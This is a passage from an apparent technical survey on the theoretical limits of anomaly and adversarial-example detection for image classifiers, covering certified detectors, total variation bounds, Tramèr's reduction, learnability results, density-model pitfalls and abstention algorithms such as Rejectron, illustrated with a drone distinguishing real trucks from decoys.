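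*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) computes a certified AUROC for a detector of manufacturing defects, but notes that too much smoothing noise can hide the defect. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) gives a proven limit on how a network reconstructs unusual records. Its certified version averaged an AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 90.8% for the uncertified version.

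Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, certify a detector for attacks on *familiar* images. Suppose the gap between any two raw scores changes by at most M per unit of Euclidean distance. If the classifier correctly labels an image "truck" and an attacker moves the image by at most ε to change the label to "bus", then "bus" leads "truck" by at most Mε. A detector that flags every image whose top class leads the runner-up by Mε or less therefore catches every such attack, and it needs only the altered image.

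A proven value of M exists for some specially built networks. For ordinary ones, Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each image. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network, their detectors caught every successful attack in the test, but only 62% to 82% of attacks were both caught and certified. With a budget of 0.5, or about 2.3 steps per value if spread evenly, one detector falsely flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

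This rule doesn't detect unfamiliar objects. In the first section, the harvester had raw scores of 7 for truck and 1 for bus. If Mε is 1, its lead of 6 is far too large to trigger the alarm, although nobody has altered the photograph.

### What the proof covers

A GOOD or ProoD certificate for a photograph z proves that the confidence is at most a computed limit B(z) for every image x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in z. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that their guarantees apply to individual images, so a photograph of another harvester needs its own computed limit. Even the next video frame of the same harvester usually needs a new certificate, because many of its pixels differ by more than 2.5 steps.

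The guaranteed AUROC assumes the worst alteration of each image but averages over the images in a test set. An opponent can also choose the starting image. Suppose developers certify 100 photographs of weapon carriers, and the limits for 70 of them fall below the detector's acceptance threshold. The opponent can use a vehicle and viewing angle like those in the other 30. Meinke and colleagues considered a measure that also assumes the worst starting image, but rejected it because a single image with high confidence would bring it close to zero.

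Printed patches and paint fall outside the budget, since the patch in the earlier example needed changes of about 160 steps. Moving the camera changes almost every pixel. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about rotations and shifts, and shows that an attacker can evade a certificate by using a different measure of change from the certificate's. A larger budget wouldn't solve the problem, because allowing changes of 160 steps to every pixel would let an attacker turn most photographs of harvesters into photographs of trucks.

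A replica defeats the certificate without altering any pixels. The certified limit B(z) is at least the confidence on z itself, and that confidence is about as high for a good plywood copy of a truck as for a real one.

Some researchers are trying to certify robustness to semantic changes in an image rather than pixel changes. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that match images with text, using the model's internal representation to measure how far an image has changed. Its certificates assume that images and text expressing the same change have closely matching representations. They allow for a limited mismatch, but someone still has to establish that the actual mismatch stays within that limit.

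The certificates for GOOD and ProoD also cover only evasion. They do not limit how far an attacker can lower the confidence for a familiar input, such as a truck, so they do not rule out forced alarms, whatever the perturbation budget.

### What the drone can infer

The developers compute a certificate from the original photograph, but the drone receives only the altered image. Suppose they have proved that no change of up to 2 steps can lower the novelty score of one harvester photograph below 55, and the alarm threshold is 50. In flight, the drone receives an image that scores 30. The image can't be that photograph with changes of up to 2 steps, but it could be a real truck, a different harvester or the same photograph with changes of 5 steps. The drone can't check whether an attacker stayed within 2 steps because it has no original to compare the image with.

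Certifying the incoming image wouldn't show whether it is authentic. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacked image can be certified, because a certificate guarantees only that the classifier gives the same answer for nearby images, even if that answer is wrong. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with 75% confidence for every image, so every image gets an uninformative certificate. They also warn that certificates can help attackers find weak points, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

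The drone could still use intervals around the image it receives. If the detector would accept every image within 2 steps of that image, and the attacker changed no pixel by more than 2 steps, then the detector would also have accepted the original, so the attacker gained nothing by changing it. But the original could still be a harvester that the detector misses without any attack. The drone would also have to reject ordinary trucks that score close to the threshold.

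## What no input-only detector can do

A better network or a tighter proof might improve on the certificates in the last section, but some limits apply to every detector that decides from the image alone. Each limit rests on assumptions, and engineers can sometimes get around it by giving the detector other evidence or a narrower task.

### The indistinguishability bound

Let P be the source of familiar images and Q the source of the images an opponent sends. A detector raises an alarm for some set A of images, so its false alarm rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between the two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of images:

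TV(P, Q) = max over sets B of |P(B) − Q(B)|

The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same image. Because A is one of the sets B,

Q(A) = P(A) + (Q(A) − P(A)) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q)

The detection rate is therefore at most the false alarm rate plus the distance. With 5% false alarms and a distance of 0.1, no detector can catch more than 15% of the opponent's images. The proof makes no assumptions about networks, scores or training, so it applies to every input-only detector, including future ones.

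Suppose the images of real trucks and plywood copies differ only in how often each kind occurs.

| What the image shows | Real trucks | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean panels | 50% | 45% |
| Blurred panels | 30% | 28% |
| Dusty panels | 15% | 12% |
| A visible seam | 5% | 15% |

The distance is 0.1, and all of it comes from the seam. A detector that flags every visible seam has a 5% false alarm rate and catches 15% of the copies, the most the bound allows at that rate. To catch more, it must flag something that is more common on real trucks than on copies. Flagging the blurred panels as well raises detection to 43% but false alarms to 35%.

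The smallest possible sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance. This is a standard result, which *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) uses for a graph problem. Here the sum is 5% + 85% = 90%. The bound also limits AUROC to ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 59.5% when TV is 0.1.

A perfect replica has a distance of zero, so the detection rate equals the false alarm rate. If that rate is 5%, the detector is no better at catching perfect replicas than an alarm that sounds at random for 5% of vehicles.

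*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same bound to programs that detect AI-written essays, including when a university limits false accusations for each student and not just on average. The bound then depends on the distance between the AI's writing and that of the student who writes most like it. With a distance of 0.05 and a 1% limit on false accusations, the program can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. A drone's operator faces the same problem if the detector must accept 95% of every type of army truck, including the oldest and most battered, because the opponent then needs to copy only the easiest type.

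Observing more frames can help detect an imperfect copy, but not a perfect one. If ten frames were independent, the distance could rise from 0.1 for a single frame to at most 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, for the sequence, which would raise the limit on detection from 15% to 70%. Consecutive frames are not independent, though, because a copy with no visible seam in one frame will usually show none in the next.

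The way around the bound is to change what the detector observes, because P and Q describe its observations, not the vehicles themselves. Suppose 90% of real trucks on the road have a warm engine but only 20% of copies do. A detector that flags cold vehicles will flag 10% of the real trucks and 80% of the copies, so the distance between P and Q with a thermal camera is at least 0.7. Adding a sensor can never reduce the distance, because a detector can ignore the extra input.

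Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found something similar in programs written by AI agents. The agents also wrote checks to report when a change in the environment made a program fail, but in four of five test domains these checks missed half or more of the failures. Adding checks on other relations in the programs' records removed most of the misses, even when the researchers picked 32 relations at random. But nobody had designed those failures to look normal, whereas a decoy's maker can add a heater to fool the thermal camera.

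### Matching the score instead of the image

The bound is an upper limit, and real detection rates can be far below it. A detector accepts every image in some region, so an opponent can use any image in that region. Suppose an opponent finds one view of a weapon carrier that the detector accepts and presents only that view. The familiar source almost never produces that exact image, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows nearly perfect detection, even though the actual detection rate is zero.

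Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a related result in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* for any detector that reduces an image to a score. Unless the score almost always determines the whole image, some other source of images produces the same distribution of scores as the familiar source, so any threshold flags the same fraction of images from each.

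Their example represents each familiar image as two independent, normally distributed numbers and uses the exact density as the score, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. An opponent can therefore move every point onto the line x₁ = x₂ without changing its score, by keeping its distance from the origin the same. For example, (3, 4) becomes about (3.54, 3.54). A point from the familiar source has zero probability of falling exactly on that line, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, but the detector does no better than guessing.

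A detector built to flag that line would catch every point on it, but the opponent could then use another line. *GradPCA* (2025) states the general result as a "no free lunch" theorem: for any detector and any familiar source, there is some unfamiliar source on which the detector does no better than guessing.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates the proof of Zhang and colleagues for tests that use one statistic, but its own method uses several. Using more statistics leaves the attacker fewer images to choose from, but the same argument applies unless the statistics together determine the image. In the attack on two feature detectors described earlier, the second detector helped only until the attacker targeted it too.

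*GradPCA* narrows the task by defining familiar inputs as those the classifier can label correctly, so the detector only has to find inputs on which the classifier is likely to fail. This is closer to what a drone needs when failures happen by chance. It doesn't help against a perfect replica of a truck, because "truck" is the correct label when a real truck produces the same image.

### Tramèr's reduction

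Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that flagging an altered image, such as a photograph of a truck, is closely linked to labelling it correctly, although flagging sounds easier because the detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

The proof concerns a classifier that may reject an image instead of labelling it. The classifier is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the altered version. Rejecting the original image counts as a failure, so a classifier can't qualify as robust by rejecting everything.

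Tramèr uses such a program to build an ordinary classifier, which always gives a label:

1. Run the program on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that the program accepts, and use the label of that one.
3. If the search finds nothing, choose a label at random.

Suppose an attacker moves a truck photograph x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the program accepts x̂, it must answer "truck", because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because the original photograph x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the program accepts it. The search may find a different image, x′, but the triangle inequality gives

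distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within that distance, the program accepts only images that it labels "truck", so the new classifier is robust at ε/2 for every photograph on which the original program was robust at ε.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, trucks lie near 2 and buses near 8. Suppose the program answers "truck" from 1 to 3 and "bus" from 7 to 9, and rejects everything else. It is robust for a truck at 2 against any move of up to 4 units. If an attacker moves the truck to 4, the program rejects it. The new classifier then searches from 2 to 6, finds accepted points only between 2 and 3, and answers "truck".

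Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

The new classifier is impractical because its search has far too many candidate images to check. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked *training* images, so the difficulty is classifying new images, not a lack of computing power. If Tramèr is right, a claim to detect attacks of 8 steps should be as surprising as a claim to classify images correctly under attacks of 4 steps.

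Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For each one, the study estimated the share of images that were safe, meaning the system labelled the original correctly and either rejected or correctly labelled the attacked version. It then compared this share with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers against perturbations half as large. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the original Mahalanobis detector and three others, one each by Miller, Raghuram and Roth and their colleagues.

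| Detector | Budget | Images safe, as claimed | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 2019 | Euclidean distance of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, 2021 | Euclidean distance of 4 | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis, 2018 | 20 brightness steps | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues, 2019 | 8 brightness steps | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art, though none of the papers said they had one. Roth's detector was one of the two exceptions. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the tests used fixed attacks instead of adaptive ones. Stronger attacks have since broken several of the detectors. One claim for handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn a 3 into a genuine 8.

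Certified results, which can't depend on a weak attack, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy at 4 steps, and a certified detector guaranteed 37% at 8 steps.

The same check applies to newer claims. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding its detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised the share of attacked images handled safely from 55.9% to 83.1% under the paper's own adaptive attack. If no better attack exists, Tramèr's theorem implies that a classifier exists that labels up to 83.1% of images correctly at half the attack budget, minus any loss from false alarms on unaltered images. A reader can compare that figure with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers at the halved budget before trusting the detector.

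The reduction covers altered images of familiar objects, because its proof needs a correct label to recover. A harvester has no correct label among the drone's four classes, so the theorem doesn't limit the detection of new kinds of object. It doesn't cover printed patches either, because the proof relies on the triangle inequality, which patch size violates. A small patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right are each a small change, but a single patch covering both would fill most of the image.

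A defender can also reply that detection may still be easier in practice, because the theorem relies on a search that nobody can run. Tramèr concedes that an unknown technique might exploit this gap. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) raises a different objection, that this measure of safety doesn't penalize a detector for rejecting even the tiniest changes. It proposes penalizing rejections, which makes the defender's task harder. The penalty is realistic for a drone that flies home after every alarm, because an opponent can force those rejections.

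### Learning from familiar images alone

Developers must learn a detector from a limited number of familiar photographs, without seeing what the opponent will send. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this can succeed. With a single familiar class, a detector's error is

(1 − a) · false alarm rate + a · miss rate

where a is the share of unfamiliar images in service. They consider a collection of possible situations, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar source. Detection is learnable for the collection if one training method gets within a margin e(n) of the lowest possible error in every situation, given n familiar photographs, and e(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

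No training method can produce the detector with the lowest error in every situation if some real objects look the same as fakes. Suppose 10% of real trucks are so muddy that their images match those of 10% of the decoys. On a road where 1% of vehicles are decoys, accepting the muddy images adds 0.1 percentage points to the error and flagging them adds 9.9. On a road where 99% are decoys, accepting them adds 9.9 points and flagging them adds 0.1. The training photographs show only real trucks, so they are the same for both roads, and adding more of them doesn't help a training method determine whether the detector should accept or flag the muddy images.

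Fang and colleagues then considered the case where no image could come from both sources. Detection was still not learnable for many kinds of detector, including fixed-size neural networks when the number of possible inputs is infinite. The set of possible digital images is finite, but it is so large that this exception helps little in practice.

They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. With a finite number of possible familiar sources, for example, learnability depends on whether, for each familiar source, a single detector can be close to optimal for all the unfamiliar sources that might accompany it. They concluded that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

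In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability, which required one amount of data to be enough for every situation in the collection. They call the original definition uniform learnability. In their non-uniform version, the amount may depend on the pair of sources, with no common upper limit, as long as the method eventually stops and returns a good detector. Several negative results became positive under this weaker definition.

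| What the developers may assume | Data needed may vary | One amount for every case |
|---|---|---|
| The two sources don't overlap | impossible | impossible |
| They are at least a known distance apart | possible | possible if familiar images span a known, limited range |
| They don't overlap, and one source has a smooth density | possible | possible if familiar images span a known, limited range |
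| They don't overlap, and any blend of two familiar images is familiar | impossible | impossible |
| The same, and familiar images have a density | possible | impossible |

The first row shows that ruling out overlap is not enough, even under the relaxed definition. A new image that differs slightly from every training photograph may be a truck the developers haven't photographed yet or a decoy, and both possibilities fit the same training set. A method that accepts such images risks missing every decoy, and one that flags them risks many false alarms. If half the incoming images are unfamiliar, every method has an expected error of at least 25% in some situations. The proof also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, because it holds even for a very simple family of detectors that contains a perfect detector for each situation.

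A simple method works for the second row. If unfamiliar images always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar ones, the detector can accept every image within τ of a training photograph and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, because none comes that close. Its false alarm rate may start high, but it falls towards zero as the training photographs cover more of the range of familiar images.

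The number of photographs needed can be enormous. Suppose an image had only 100 values, each spread evenly and independently over a range of 4τ, and the distance between two images was the largest difference in any one value. One photograph would then cover at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ of the familiar images, so a false alarm rate of 5% would require more than 10³⁰ photographs. Real images are far less varied, which is one reason detectors work at all.

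Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties such as separation. This is a good response to the pessimistic theorems when inputs arrive by chance, but a weaker one when an opponent chooses them, because a decoy's maker works to bring the copy closer than τ, and no assumption by the drone's developers prevents that. Methods that may abstain on some inputs can have guarantees against arbitrary ones, but those guarantees are of a different kind, as the next section explains.

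### Why an exact density can rank images wrongly

Even if developers knew the exact probability density of familiar images, flagging low-density images would not guarantee that they detect unfamiliar ones. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that which images this method flags depends on how the camera encodes them.

A density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching the scale lowers it and compressing the scale raises it. If a single number x describes an image and the camera stores z = f(x), the change-of-variables formula is

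density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|

For images with many values, the divisor is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f expands volume near x. Suppose x is the light reaching the sensor, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the camera stores f(x) = √x, which gives dark tones more of the scale. The slope f′(x) is then 1/(2√x).

| Image | Light x | Density of x | Slope | Density of z |
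|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at dusk | 0.01 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Truck at noon | 0.64 | 1 | 0.625 | 1.6 |

The noon image has a lower density than the dusk image when both are measured in light, so it looks more novel, but the order reverses when they are measured in stored values. Both densities are exact, and both encodings hold the same information.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible encoding in which each image's density equals its score. This encoding needs to change only one coordinate. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, another reversible encoding can swap the densities of any chosen familiar image and any chosen unfamiliar one.

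They also give an example with ordinary pixels, where almost all are shades of near-black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the near-black shades are spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have the same density, and a density threshold would flag only the grey.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed flagging images whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any one sequence with 75 heads, but it almost never occurs because there are so many sequences with about 75 heads. A typicality test would therefore flag the all-heads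 sequence. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a reversible encoding can also make the density the same everywhere, in which case the test flags nothing.

Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 often assign a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Zhang and colleagues instead blame imperfect models for this. They argue that the true density of house-number images should be zero, because CIFAR-10's source would never produce one, and that no encoding can raise it above zero.

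They show that a small error can cause the reversal. Suppose there are a million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar images gives each of them a probability of one in a million. Each familiar image gets 0.99 in a million, so the model ranks every unfamiliar image as more familiar than every familiar one. It would still generate familiar images 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them would fall only from −13.816 to −13.826.

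In reply, Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the sources are completely separate, because even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. The explanation by Zhang and colleagues is plausible for house numbers, but it offers little protection against an opponent who builds replicas, since a good replica produces images that the familiar source also produces.

When the sources overlap, a wrong model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than an exact one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) illustrates this with familiar values from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model wrongly centred on −2 gives 92.1%, because it rates larger values as less familiar. But an opponent who learned where the model was centred could send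 values centred on −2 instead, which would lower the AUROC to 14.5%.

Recent methods work around the problem without removing it. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) adds stronger disturbances to images that differ more from a stored set of familiar ones, which lowers their likelihood. The correction still works when the density model receives noise instead of the image. This suggests that much of the method's performance comes from the comparison with stored images, so an attacker would probably target that comparison. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps many likelihoods from inside the model and judges images in batches. A batch could reveal that every image lies on one line, as in the earlier example, but a drone that meets a single decoy has no batch to judge.

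Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating the missing assumption, for example by dividing the familiar density by a background density that describes what anomalies should look like. Re-encoding the image divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the background density is exactly right, the ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at any false alarm rate. Developers can estimate the background from examples for types of decoy they have already photographed, but they have to guess it for new types, and an opponent who learns the guess can choose images that score as familiar.

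## Guarantees against arbitrary inputs when the system may abstain

The limits in the last section apply to a detector that must decide whether an image is unfamiliar. A drone's developers may care more about whether the drone's answer is wrong. If the drone may abstain, giving no answer and leaving the decision to a fallback, developers can prove a bound on its wrong answers even when an opponent can choose any inputs, with no perturbation budget. But the proofs rely on assumptions that are hard to meet for camera images.

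### A cut-off and an interval

Suppose the drone must decide from a vehicle's length alone whether it is an army truck. The training set has four vehicles. The ones that are 4 and 5 metres long are not trucks, and the ones that are 8 and 9 metres long are.

The developers might assume that a vehicle is a truck exactly when its length exceeds some cut-off. Any cut-off that fits the training set lies between 5 and 8 metres. A 30-metre vehicle is far longer than anything in the set, but it exceeds all these cut-offs, so the drone can safely label it a truck. A 6.5-metre vehicle is much closer to the training examples, but it exceeds only some of the cut-offs, so the drone must abstain to be certain of avoiding a mistake.

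If the true rule is an interval instead, trucks have both a minimum and a maximum length. The maximum could be 10 metres or 40, so some rules that fit the training set classify the 30-metre vehicle as a truck and others do not.

| Vehicle length | Distance to nearest training example | Answer if the truth is a cut-off | Answer if the truth is an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m | not a truck | not a truck |
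| 6.5 m | 1.5 m | abstain | abstain |
| 8.5 m | 0.5 m | truck | truck |
| 30 m | 21 m | truck | abstain |

The system abstains when the rules that fit the training data disagree, so more labels can resolve the disagreement. If the training set also held a 12-metre bus labelled "not a truck", every interval that fits would end before 12 metres, and the drone could safely answer "not a truck" for the 30-metre vehicle. A novelty detector based on distance would treat that vehicle the same way with or without the bus in the training set.

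The answer also depends on which kind of rule the developers assume, and the four training examples fit both kinds. If they assume a cut-off and the true rule is an interval, the drone may confidently misclassify a 30-metre vehicle as a truck.

### Rejectron

Abstaining whenever the rules that fit the training data disagree can be far too cautious. Suppose a vehicle is a truck when its length falls within some interval, but none of the training vehicles is a truck. A short interval could fit between any two training lengths, so the rules disagree about every new length. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warned that this approach can abstain on every test input, even when the inputs come from the same source as the training data.

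Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoided this with an algorithm called Rejectron, which examines a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding what to reject. The opponent knows the training data, the true rule, the classifier and the algorithm, and may replace any inputs in the batch with anything at all. Rejectron then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that labels every training example correctly.
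2. Among the rules that also fit the training set, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which h and c differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label the remaining inputs.

The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule fits the training set, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. This argument holds no matter how the opponent chose the batch.

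False alarms are limited because the accepted region is simple. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a few rules from a limited class define the region. No round rejects a training example, and a region this simple that contains all the training examples will very probably contain most new familiar inputs too.

The size of the class matters here. Its VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for intervals. With n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate and the false alarm rate are both at most

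ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For intervals, with n at 10,000 and δ at 1%, the limit is 7.6%. In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the training source, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no method can avoid the square root here.

The limit applies to the batch as a whole. In a batch of 10,000 inputs, 7.6% is 760, so an attacker who puts 500 harvesters in the batch could get a wrong answer for every one without exceeding the limit. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) instead gives guarantees for individual inputs, each with a radius within which an attacker's changes cannot make the answer wrong. It also assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class.

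Rejectron needs the batch because an opponent who finds a single error can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this by finding one misclassified image for each of eight handwritten letters and making 3,000 copies of each image, with one pixel per copy changed by at most 4 brightness steps. SelectiveNet, a network that decides what to reject without seeing any test inputs, had a reported error rate of 76.8% under this attack. A simple program trained to tell test images from training images had a low error rate and few false alarms. But the attack was not designed to evade that program. Thousands of nearly identical images are also easy to notice as a group, and an opponent trying to hide one truck would not produce such a group.

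A variant called URejectron uses no labels. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. In the cut-off example, rules with cut-offs at 10 and 40 metres both classify all four training lengths as "not a truck" but disagree at 30. If the batch contained enough 30-metre vehicles, URejectron would reject them, although the labels show that the drone could answer safely. Because it doesn't use labels, URejectron behaves more like a novelty detector.

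### A price for each abstention

Goldwasser and colleagues limited errors and false alarms separately. Kalai and Kanade instead assigned a loss of 1 to each mistake and a smaller loss, α, to each abstention. Their method chooses abstentions to minimise the largest total loss possible under any rule that fits the training set.

Suppose again that the truth is an interval and no training vehicle is a truck. Let α be 0.1, and let 100 test vehicles fall into 100 different gaps between the training lengths. An interval containing test vehicles from two gaps would also contain a training example between them, so at most one of the 100 vehicles is a truck. Answering "not a truck" every time gives a loss of at most 1, while abstaining every time gives a loss of 10, so the method answers. If all 100 vehicles fall into the same gap, one interval could contain them all. Answering could give a loss of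 100, so the method abstains.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per test input is at most

α · (share of inputs the opponent changed) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

For intervals, if n = 10,000, δ = 1%, and 5% of the inputs are changed, the total is 0.5% + 0.6% = 1.1%. Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root because they limit the combined loss directly, without separately limiting how often the system rejects familiar inputs.

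### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A drone usually has to respond to each image before it sees the next. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs into which an opponent can insert any number of its own. The system answers or abstains on each input, then learns the correct label. Every mistake counts against the system, but an abstention counts only if the opponent did not insert that input.

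If the correct rule is a cut-off, the system can avoid all mistakes by answering only when every cut-off that fits the earlier data gives the same answer. These cut-offs can disagree about the nth familiar input only if it is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier familiar input on its side. The chance of this is at most 2/n, so the expected number of abstentions over 10,000 familiar inputs is at most about 20.

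If the trucks are the inputs that fall within an interval, the system can answer whenever the nearest labelled inputs on both sides have the same label. It may make one mistake, when the first truck appears between two vehicles that aren't trucks, but that mistake reveals where the interval is.

The general method measures uncertainty by how many different ways the remaining rules could label random familiar inputs. It abstains if both answers would leave this uncertainty high. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake removes at least a fixed fraction of it. This calculation requires knowing the distribution of familiar inputs. The 2025 thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* corrected inaccuracies in the original proofs and extended part of the theory to randomly mislabelled data.

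Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the bounds in November 2026. For a known distribution and any β above zero,

mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

expected abstentions on familiar inputs ≤ 2T/β

For intervals, when T and β are both 10,000, the system makes at most 64 mistakes and on average abstains on at most two familiar inputs, however many inputs the opponent inserts. But if d is 1,000, the limit on mistakes is about 32,000, which is more than the number of inputs.

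If the distribution is unknown, making fewer mistakes requires many more abstentions. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proved that, even for some very simple classes, either the mistakes or the false abstentions must grow at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method for every class with a finite VC dimension d. Blanchard and colleagues then achieved mistakes that grow like Tʳ and false abstentions that grow like d · T^(1 − r), for any r from 0 up to 1, and in general no method can improve this tradeoff by more than a constant factor. With a million inputs and r at 0.5, there would be on the order of 1,000 mistakes and 1,000d false abstentions.

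These results for an unknown distribution assume that the opponent fixes its inputs in advance. If the opponent can watch the system and react, comparable guarantees exist only for classes with extra structure, such as linear rules. The second case is the realistic one for a drone, because an opponent on the ground can see when it turns back.

### Computation and deep networks

Rejectron's search for the rule that disagrees most can be intractable even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on that set. If the test and training inputs come from the same distribution, the learner must accept with high probability. One method compares averages, such as the means of individual input values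 and of their products, and rejects the test set if these differ from the training averages. This method is efficient for linear rules and small decision trees when the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian.

Such tests could reject every input after a tiny change in the distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents versions that accept moderate changes, and efficient methods that reject individual inputs. These also need assumptions about the training distribution.

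Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that efficient learning requires such assumptions, even for linear rules, if certain problems are as hard as is widely believed. When a test rejects a whole set, it has detected some difference from the training data, and their proof uses this difference to decide whether to reject each input. Rejecting whole sets is therefore no easier in general than rejecting single inputs, a task that *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) had linked to a known hard problem. For linear rules, a learner can avoid this difficulty if it can first request labels for inputs it chooses.

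Progress on neural networks is much more limited. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a fully polynomial-time method for networks with one hidden layer, again under assumptions about the training distribution. This result does not cover deep perception networks such as ResNet-50, which has about 50 layers, and its assumptions are hard to justify for road photographs, whose distribution has no known simple formula.

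Large networks also cause a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels could agree with h on every training image and disagree with it on every test image, so Rejectron would reject the entire test batch. The bound on rejections of familiar images reflects this, since keeping it at 5% would require around 800 billion training images if d were 25 million, about the number of weights in ResNet-50.

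Practical versions train a second network to agree with the first on training images and disagree with it on test images. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses such networks to test for harmful changes in the data, and *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses them to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if training fails to find the greatest disagreement, the estimated limit is lower but may be false. The system then looks safer than it is, as did the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested when the attacks on them were weak.

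### Assumptions about camera images

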